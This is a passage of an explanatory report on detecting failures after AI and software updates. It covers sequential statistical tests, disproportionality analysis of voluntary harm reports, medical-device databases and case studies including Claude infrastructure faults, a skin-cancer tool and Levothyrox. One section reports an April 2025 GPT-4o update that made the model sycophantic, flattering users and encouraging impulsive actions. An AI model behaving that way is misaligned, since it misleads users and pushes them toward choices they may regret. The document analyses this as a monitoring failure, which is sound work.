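Suppose 10% of the old version's outputs were failures of some kind, and 1% were harmful actions. The team wants to know whether the update has raised the rate of harmful actions to 3%. Staff grade 100 random outputs from the new version each day. Each harmful action multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and every other output multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

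| Day | All failures | Harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 20.6 |

The ratio passes 19 on the fourth day, and the team raises an alarm. The total failure rate over the four days is 40 in 400, or 10%, the same as before the update. A similar test for a rise in the total rate from 10% to 12% would give a ratio of about 0.45, which slightly favours no rise.

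Wald's test would need about 200 to 300 outputs on average in this example, compared with about 490 for a single test at a planned date with the same error rates. But it assumes that the team knows the old rate accurately and that the outputs are independent. If the three harmful actions on the fourth day all came from one user's conversation, the evidence would be weaker than the ratio suggests. A team that monitors five failure types also has to divide the false alarm rate it allows among them, and allowing 1% for each type raises the upper boundary from 19 to 95.

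Wald's test stops when it reaches the lower boundary, so it can end before a fault that takes weeks to appear. For indefinite monitoring, teams can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which resets the likelihood ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that months of good results can't offset a sudden rise in failures. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so teams set its alarm limit based on how often they can tolerate one.

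Newer tests, called anytime-valid, let the team stop at any time and for any reason. They work like a series of fair bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the rate of harmful actions is still 1%. Each harmful action triples the gambler's money, and each other output multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the money will ever reach 20 dollars is then at most one in 20. The gambler's money equals the likelihood ratio, so a team that raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks. In the example, this alarm also comes on the fourth day.

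These bets pay off fastest if the true rate is near 3%. If the team can't guess the size of the rise, it can split the starting dollar among bets on 2%, 3% and 5% and add up the results. The combined bet is still fair, but each part starts with less money, so an alarm usually takes longer than it would with a single bet on the right rate.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

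OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before releasing it. Tests on fixed sets of cases, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

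A/B tests prevent differences between users from being mistaken for effects of the update, but they can't correct a badly chosen outcome measure. People often like being agreed with, so a model that agrees too much can raise the ratings meant to detect failures. The update made this problem worse by adding users' ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment is that this probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers, though it says several changes may have contributed. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A sequential test on the ratings would have made OpenAI confident of the wrong conclusion sooner.

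Users also rate answers before many of the consequences appear. A user may be pleased with an answer that encourages them to quit their job, and months later regret having quit.

The release started on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. Volunteers who know they are trying something new may notice more than ordinary users, but their failure rate can't be used as the rate for all users.

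### Faults that reached only some Claude users

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models worse for some users and not others. Anthropic had updated the system around the models but had not replaced the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's technical account. On August 5, the routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

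The routing fault affected some people much more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. For example, 1,000 users might send 100 messages each, with 0.8% of all messages going to the wrong server. If the system routed each message independently, about 550 people would have at least one misrouted message, and only one or two would have five or more. If the first message settled the route for all 100, the same overall rate would mean that eight people had all their messages misrouted and the other 992 had none.

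About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The rate of misrouting also varied with where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% of requests through Google's.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score barely changes. McAllister adds that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and that the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that the reports "didn't point to any single cause." Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change.

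An average over all requests would also have hidden the fault in its first weeks. Suppose requests normally fail 10% of the time, and those on the wrong server fail 20% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.08%. Detecting that would take more than two million graded requests from before the fault and as many from after it. But if the team had recorded which type of server handled each request, about 200 from each type would have been enough. Live monitoring should therefore break down results by server, platform and software version, as well as by groups of people.

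Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began, but took two more weeks to apply the correction everywhere. In its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its public systems, and it has added a test for unexpected characters. That test monitors a single failure type, so it should detect a recurrence even if overall quality looks normal. InfoQ reports that the programmer Mike Hearn criticized an apparent absence of unit tests and thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on more evaluations.

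### Three more changes in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes. The company traced users' complaints to three separate changes to Claude Code and related products:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
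| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium, deliberately exchanging one type of failure for another. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Medium effort reduced those delays but gave slightly worse answers in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic restored the old default after users said they would rather have better answers and choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

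The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The bug passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and staff had trouble reproducing it because two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, interfered. An average over all sessions would also have diluted the effect, since many sessions are never idle for an hour.

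The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two of its models. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different requests at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic now promises gradual releases and a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions.

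### Two versions of a skin-cancer tool

Medical monitoring can link an AI system's output to a later diagnosis. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, report on DERM, a tool that assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. Two English hospitals used it for patients whom family doctors had referred with suspected skin cancer. Version A ran from July 2021 to April 2022, and version B replaced it until October 2022. The study gives results for 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis. Adding the two hospitals together gives:

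| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lesions that DERM referred | 1,666 of 3,227 (51.6%) | 600 of 2,209 (27.2%) |
| Lesions needing referral that DERM called benign | 134 of 2,117 (6.3%) | 123 of 1,018 (12.1%) |
| All referral errors | 1,800 of 5,344 (33.7%) | 723 of 3,227 (22.4%) |
| Cancers that DERM did not label as cancer | 31 of 902 (3.4%) | 2 of 248 (0.8%) |

The last row uses a separate definition because DERM can refer a cancer under another label, as it did with both cancers in version B's column.

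Version B made fewer errors overall and was better at detecting cancers. But the share of lesions needing referral that it called benign nearly doubled, rising at both hospitals. These misses made up 7% of version A's referral errors and 17% of version B's. The study's abstract reports how often DERM detected cancers, including melanoma, and how often it recognised benign lesions, but it doesn't report this change.

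The extra misses were probably less serious than missed cancers. DERM had minimum detection targets for the main skin cancers and for two conditions that can develop into cancer, and Thomas and colleagues write that it met or exceeded the expected level for every cancerous and precancerous type. The extra misses were therefore most likely atypical moles, for which the study mentions no target. Someone who counts only missed cancers would consider version B a clear improvement.

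This is a before-and-after comparison, and the patients differed. Cancers made up 17% of version A's lesions and only 8% of version B's. Some of this difference may come from delayed outcomes, because the study excluded lesions still awaiting a final diagnosis, and a cancer diagnosis required laboratory confirmation. Since DERM rarely misses cancers, the smaller share of cancers explains part of the rise in misses, but not all of it. Among lesions that needed referral but weren't cancer, version B classified 123 of 770 as benign (16%), compared with at most 134 of 1,215 (11%) for version A. That gap is larger than chance would explain. Running version B on version A's photographs would show how much of it comes from the software.

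Results by skin type are too sparse to compare the versions. Together, the two versions correctly cleared 39 of 88 benign lesions (44%) on the two darkest skin types. If each version had done as well on these lesions as it did on benign lesions in general, the figure would have been about 64%. The study doesn't report how many of the 39 each version cleared, so it can't show whether the update narrowed this gap. DERM's monitoring also did not record sex or ethnicity.

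The hospitals had an unusually good way of finding missed lesions. A consultant dermatologist working with the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, reviewed every patient whom DERM marked for discharge. These reviews led to 12 cancer diagnoses among version A's patients and none among version B's. The team also looked for patients who came back with the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, conclude that hospitals can drop the second review for low-risk lesions. That would save dermatologists' time but remove the main source of information about what DERM misses. Reviewing a random tenth of discharges would keep some of that information and still save most of the time.

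### What the law requires

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change. An optional predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance for a set of future updates. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, explain that a plan specifies what may change, how the maker will test each kind of change, and how the updates relate to monitoring after release.

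Such a plan can detect a shift in the composition of failures only if its tests check for one. Version B would have passed a plan that used only DERM's stated targets, but a required minimum detection rate for each type of lesion would catch a rise in missed atypical moles.

Article 83 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has been binding on manufacturers since May 2021. It requires a system for "actively and systematically gathering, recording and analysing relevant data" throughout a device's lifetime (Niemiec, 2022, *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*). Manufacturers must use the data to update their assessment of benefits and risks. Article 83 doesn't require them to compare software versions or to break failures down by type or group.

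Article 88 of the same regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, including some that aren't serious individually, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. A rise in one type of incident could therefore trigger a report even if the total stayed flat, provided the manufacturer tracks that type separately. Device report databases lack the exposure data that a manufacturer's own monitoring can include.

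Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of those requirements concern specific groups of people. For example, a system's instructions must, where appropriate, describe its performance for the groups it is meant for. But Article 72 itself doesn't require providers to compare failures before and after an update.

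The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, medical devices don't yet fall under Article 72 in late 2026. The high-risk rules cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, so an update can bring an older system under these rules.

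Ardic and Dinc find that American, European and British expectations for heart devices are converging on continuous monitoring across clinically relevant groups. They warn that a single headline measure can miss a clinically significant decline. They propose a dashboard that links each measure to a planned response, but they haven't validated it in use. These rules apply less to general-purpose chatbots. Article 72 covers high-risk systems, so it would not have required OpenAI to monitor ChatGPT for sycophancy or Anthropic to compare its servers.

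## Detecting changes in voluntary reports of harm

Regulators, researchers and customers seldom see a company's own monitoring data and often have only voluntary reports. These reports come without a reliable count of how many people used the product, so fifty reports of liver damage may mean that a drug is dangerous, or that it is fairly safe and millions of people take it.

Drug regulators therefore compare an event's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about others. An analyst can likewise compare an event's share of the reports about the new version of an AI system with its share of the reports about the old version.

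### Two reporting ratios

Suppose the old version of a system drew 200 reports, 10 of them about a failure of type X. The new version has drawn 2,000, of which 200 are about type X:

| | Type X | Other types | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 200 (*a*) | 1,800 (*b*) | 2,000 |
| Old version | 10 (*c*) | 190 (*d*) | 200 |

Analysts use two main ratios:

proportional reporting ratio = (*a* / (*a* + *b*)) / (*c* / (*c* + *d*)) = 10% / 5% = 2.0

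reporting odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = 38,000 / 18,000 = 2.11

The two estimates are close whenever type X is a small share of both versions' reports. Both are rough because the old version has only 10 reports of type X. The 95% confidence interval for the proportional ratio runs from 1.1 to 3.7.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, lists the thresholds analysts use most. One requires at least three reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a proportional ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. The example meets both, but its chi-square of 4.7 is only just high enough for the second. An analyst would then read the reports to see whether they describe a real and new problem.

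Readers should check which formula a study used. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the proportional ratio the other way round. Under that definition, the new version's share of type X reports (200 of 210) is divided by its share of all other reports (1,800 of 1,990), which gives only 1.05. The odds ratio is 2.11 either way.

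### What cancels out and what does not

The new version has ten times as many reports as the old one, but the ratios don't depend on the reason. For each type of failure:

reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that people report

The number of uses is the same for type X as for every other type, so it cancels in the odds ratio. If "change" means the new value divided by the old one, then:

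reporting odds ratio = (change in X's failure rate / change in the other failure rate) × (change in X's reporting / change in other reporting)

This odds ratio would still be 2.11 if the number of users rose tenfold, or if a new "report a problem" button made people more likely to report every type of failure by the same factor. It then measures a change in the composition of failures, specifically in the balance between type X and the other types.

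It can't show that harm rose. Suppose people used the old version a million times and their reporting habits haven't changed. Any of these histories would produce the same 2,000 reports:

| Uses of the new version | Type X reports per million uses (old version: 10) | Other reports per million uses (old version: 190) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 | 180 |
| 20 million | 10 | 90 |
| 40 million | 5 | 45 |

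Type X has become twice as common in the first row, has not changed in the second and has become half as common in the third. Because shares always add up to 100%, the analyst can't tell these cases apart without exposure data.

The review of disproportionality methods advises against using the ratios to compare one drug's safety with another's, because doctors give different drugs to different patients and don't report on them equally. Two versions of one product are easier to compare because they usually have mostly the same users and the same channel for complaints. That advantage disappears if the update attracted new users or received news coverage.

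Researchers often ignore these limits. The review cites a check of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the causal link, neglected biases or used the ratios to rank drugs by safety.

### Shrinking small counts

Ratios of observed to expected reports are unreliable when counts are small. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports of an event for some product and one arrives, the ratio is 10. A large database covers thousands of products and events, so a list ranked by raw ratios would have many such chance results at the top. Bayesian methods shrink these ratios towards 1, especially those based on the fewest reports.

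The information component is the logarithm, to base 2, of observed over expected reports. The expected count is the product's total reports times the event's total reports, divided by all reports in the database. A common version adds half a report to each count:

information component = log<sub>2</sub>((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

One report against 0.1 expected has a raw ratio of 10, but its shrunken ratio is 1.5/0.6, or 2.5, and its information component is 1.3. With 100 reports against 10 expected, the raw ratio is also 10, but the shrunken ratio is 9.6 and the information component is 3.3. Analysts usually count a result as a signal if the lower end of the information component's 95% interval is above zero.

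The empirical Bayes geometric mean uses the database itself to set the amount of shrinkage. The analyst estimates how the true ratios vary across all pairs of product and event, using a mixture of two gamma distributions. Combining that general pattern with a pair's count gives a range of plausible ratios for the pair, and the geometric mean of this range is the estimate. The estimate stays close to the general pattern for a pair with two or three reports, and close to the raw ratio for a pair with hundreds. Analysts usually flag a pair if the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2.

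Tan and colleagues recommend reporting the size and uncertainty of each ratio as well as whether it passed a threshold. In their example, two estimates of 1.5 have intervals of 1.05 to 4.95 and 1.45 to 1.65. Both would count as signals, but the second is far more reliable.

These methods need adjusting before an analyst can use them to compare two versions of one product. In the example, the standard expected count is 2,000 × 210/2,200, or 191, against 200 observed reports. The information component is only 0.07, because the new version accounts for 91% of all the reports and the formula compares it mostly with itself. If the analyst calculates the expected count from the old version's share alone (5% of 2,000, or 100), the information component is 1.0, meaning the observed count is twice the expected count. But the usual interval would be too narrow, because it would ignore the uncertainty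 in the old version's 10 reports.

### Publicity, masking and duplicates

The odds ratio is misleading if people's willingness to report one type of failure changes more than their willingness to report the rest, which can happen after news stories or official warnings. Suppose a story about type X prompted 100 of the 200 type X reports about the new version. Without them, type X would make up 100 of 1,900 reports, and the proportional ratio would be 1.05 instead of 2.0. Drug safety researchers call this distortion notoriety bias, and it is a central issue in the case of Levothyrox, a thyroid drug whose maker changed its formula in 2017.

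An analyst who suspects notoriety bias can calculate the ratio for each month and check whether it rose before the story or only afterwards. Dating each report by when the failure happened doesn't remove the bias, because a story also prompts people to report failures from months earlier.

Many reports about one failure can also hide a change in another. Suppose the new version had a long outage that added 2,000 reports. Type X would then make up 200 of 4,000 reports, or 5%, and its ratio would fall to 1.0. The signal would disappear even though nothing about type X had changed. Recalculating the ratio without the outage reports would restore the signal.

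A poor choice of comparison can hide a signal too. In the review's example, a cancer drug that damages the heart may show a clear signal against all other drugs but none against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. An analyst who compares a chatbot only with other chatbots could likewise miss a failure they all share. The review recommends starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

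Duplicate reports inflate counts. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, one event produces four records in the US database of medical device reports if a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a member of the public all report it. A single accident could therefore satisfy the usual minimum of three reports. Software can remove many duplicates, but no method finds them all, so the review recommends looking for the rest while reading individual reports.

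Voluntary reports work best for rare and striking events, so a low ratio is weak evidence of safety. Heart attacks are common without any drug, so a doctor may not suspect the patient's painkiller. The review cites research suggesting that health records and insurance claims could have revealed the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib about four years earlier than voluntary reports did. Similarly, users might well report a chatbot that insults them but not one that gets slightly more dates wrong.

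A few reports of a sufficiently unusual harm can be enough to start an investigation without any statistics. In 1961 the doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* asking whether readers had seen limb malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. An analyst who discards every failure type with fewer than three reports could miss a warning like that.

### Groups that appear too often in the reports

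Reports can also suggest that a system harms some people more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. If a group accounts for 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

The group might have suffered more harm, or it might just report more readily. Two quantities separate these explanations. A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number. Then:

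over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

If the analyst assumes that no group's relative reporting exceeds 1.25, a group with an over-representation of at least 1.75 has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. The reports can't confirm this assumption. If the group's relative reporting were 1.75, an over-representation of 1.75 would imply only average risk.

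Unlike the reporting ratios, this method requires some exposure data, namely the share of users in each group. But it does not require the total number of users or the share of failures that people report.

Dai and colleagues turn the comparison into a sequential test that an analyst can update after every report. One version uses fair bets like those used to monitor live systems, placing a separate bet for each group against the claim that its over-representation is below a chosen limit. Dividing the permitted false alarm rate among the groups delays detection only slightly. If two groups are equally over-represented, the test tends to detect the larger one first.

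The researchers first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set the limit at 2 and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. Raising the limit to 3 delayed the first alarm only to April 5. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in 2021 doctors first had to notice it. The researchers also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

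The second experiment used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders. Here the harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had collected reports of such refusals, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. The table shows averages for the betting test across 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age:

| Who reports a refusal | Reports before first alarm, limit 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before first alarm, limit 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
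|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had suffered more harm than average, even when most reports came from people whose refusals were easier to justify. But the assumption about reporting did not guarantee this result. The highest relative reporting of any group was 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 in the three simulations, all above the 1.25 limit from the worked example. With a relative reporting of 2.7, even an over-representation of 1.8 would guarantee a relative risk of only 0.67, which is below average. The method worked here because the flagged groups faced large disparities. It might do worse where differences in harm are small and differences in reporting are large.

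A before-and-after comparison needs a weaker assumption than the analysis by Dai and colleagues, who did not study updates. The analyst must assume that the update did not change how readily a group reports harm relative to other users, but doesn't need to know whether the group reports more or less readily than they do. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users throughout, and its share of reports rises from 15% to 30% after an update. Its share of reports has gone from 1.5 to 3 times its share of users. If the group's relative reporting has not changed, its relative risk has doubled too.

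### What US device reports show about AI products

In the United States, a database called MAUDE receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may do so. These legal duties don't supply the missing denominator, because a manufacturer can report only the events it hears about. The FDA says in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that the reports are not meant for calculating rates, tracking changes in rates over time or comparing devices.

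Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, made the first systematic study of MAUDE's reports on AI devices. They analysed 823 of the about 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product categories, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports (63%).

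In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest product categories together account for only 82% of the reports, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%. Either way, the mix of reports on "AI devices" mostly reflects a few products, so a change at one manufacturer could look like an industry-wide trend. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer may have many reports because it is unusually diligent about filing them.

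The database's categories are also unreliable. It classified 91% of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the device was involved. One report classified as an injury concerned a heart scan analysis that missed a problem, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. Meanwhile, a hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, below the usual minimum of three, but both were for failing to send emergency alerts, and another such failure could kill someone.

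Many failures of AI devices would never appear in voluntary reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. No single patient can tell that the device is wrong, because an 80% chance allows for being healthy. The error can be detected only by comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group.

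Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined which kinds of problem were associated with recalls. They followed 903 AI devices and combined MAUDE reports with manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

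The recall rate seemed to vary with the type of problem reported. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, where someone had not used the device as the manufacturer expected, and 11 of the 38 with reported software problems. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that usage problems were associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, though the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. Their model didn't account for whether a report came before the recall, so these figures don't show that the reports gave advance warning. The researchers found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

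The FDA is changing how it publishes these reports. In March 2026, it launched a single Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases that together handled about six million reports a year. The FDA planned for AEMS to replace MAUDE by the end of May, but in late July its MAUDE search page still described monthly updates, so the move may not have been complete.

The move to AEMS could create a false shift in composition. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that companies' reporting duties stay the same but the FDA is ending support for some of the codes that classify adverse events. If a code for one type of failure disappears, its cases will be filed under other codes, and the mix of reported failures will change even if the devices don't. Analysts should therefore translate reports from before and after the change into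 the same codes before comparing them. AEMS also publishes reports faster and draws charts automatically, which Morgan Lewis expects will lead more people to misread trends.

### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, after the device had been on sale for about three years, its seller Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compares the reports to the FDA before and after:

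| | Before AI (about three years) | After AI (about four years) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 8 | at least 100 |
| Injuries | 1 | at least 10 |

Most of the later injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. The lawsuits include claims that the product was safer before the change and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims.

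Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the AI technology and any injury.

Reports per year rose about ninefold. But Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi in either period, so the rise could mean that the device became more dangerous, that surgeons used it more often or that people became more willing to report harm. The lawsuits and the interest in AI may also have prompted some reports.

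The mix of reports barely changed. Injuries made up one in eight reports before and about one in ten afterwards, a proportional ratio of about 0.8. This doesn't show that operations remained as safe, because the ratio would be the same if injuries and malfunctions had both become nine times as common per operation. The ratio is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 5.5, because the earlier period had only one injury.

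A more informative study would sort all the reports by what went wrong. If reports of wrong instrument positions made up a larger share after the update, and reports about competing navigation systems showed no such change over the same years, the case for investigating the software would be stronger. Investigators could then run the old and new software on recordings of the same operations, if the company still has the recordings and both versions.

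Reuters also searched for reports on every product on the FDA's list of AI devices and found at least 1,401 between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern cables or batteries, or may not mention the cause. Even reports that describe an AI error may be wrong. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

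### Whether reports record the software version

To compare two versions, an analyst has to know which one each report concerns. The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes the model, catalogue and lot numbers, the date of manufacture and a device identifier, but no separate field for the software version, although the written description may mention it. The device identifier is of limited help because, according to openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, some reports lack identifier data and nobody has validated the data that exist.

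The analyst usually has to infer which version was involved from the dates of the event and the update. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of reports on AI devices had no event date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Hospitals may also install an update months apart, so a report from November could concern either version.

Such mistakes usually make a shift look smaller than it is. In the example at the start of this section, type X made up 5% of the old version's reports and 10% of the new version's. If a random fifth of the reports filed under the old version actually concern the new one, type X's apparent share of the old version's reports rises to 6%, and the proportional ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

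Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. That would at least give outside investigators a list of dates. A version field that the device fills in automatically would be better, because nurses and patients would not need to know which software was running. Investigators could calculate the rate of reports per use if they also knew how many times people used each version.

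Some researchers call this kind of work algorithmovigilance, a term that the physician Peter Embi proposed in 2021 by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety. The analogy fails for updates because the software in a device can change several times a year under the same name, whereas a drug normally keeps the same composition for years.

### Incident databases and complaints about chatbots

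General databases of AI incidents cover a much wider range of systems than MAUDE, but they are less suited to calculating shares. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first reported incident, so a failure that harmed a hundred people in the same way may count as one incident. New incidents, unlike variants, must also have already been reported elsewhere, so publicity, which distorts drug reports, is almost a requirement for inclusion.

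Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude such catalogues from their method because the catalogues tend to collect isolated, large-scale events instead of many people's experiences of one system. The catalogues are better for learning how a particular failure happened. For example, *Incident 1436* in the AI Incident Database records one of the TruDi stroke cases, with the patient's allegation, the companies' denial and the dates of the AI announcement and the operation. An investigator could use such entries to list failure types before comparing two versions.

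Complaints about chatbots and programming assistants can number in the thousands, but they have the same weaknesses as voluntary reports of harm from drugs. After a few users claim in widely read posts that a model has got worse, others look for mistakes and report ones they would previously have ignored. One user may also post the same complaint in several places.

Sorting complaints by symptom might have helped Anthropic trace the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 sooner. General publicity about a decline would probably have increased complaints of every kind across all sessions, but the bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning should have raised the share of complaints about forgetfulness mainly among people returning to idle sessions. An outsider could seldom make this comparison from public posts, because few people mention how long they were away. The provider could make it by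 attaching the software version and session details to each complaint sent through the product, with the user's permission.

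## The 2017 reformulation of the thyroid drug Levothyrox

In March 2017, the German company Merck replaced Levothyrox, the thyroid tablets that most French patients were taking, with a reformulated version. The tablets contain levothyroxine, a synthetic form of a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. The new version kept this active ingredient but replaced lactose, an inactive one, with mannitol and citric acid. France's medicines agency, the ANSM, had asked for tablets that kept their strength better in storage. Merck withdrew the old tablets, so patients had no choice about switching. *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (Concordet, Gandia et al., 2019) cites an official estimate that about 2.19 million patients had switched by June.

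Small differences in dose matter with this drug. Doctors adjust each patient's dose using a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. If some patients absorbed 15% more from the new tablets and others 15% less, both groups could fall ill while average absorption stayed the same, just as negative and positive flips can leave an error rate unchanged.

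### Equivalent on average

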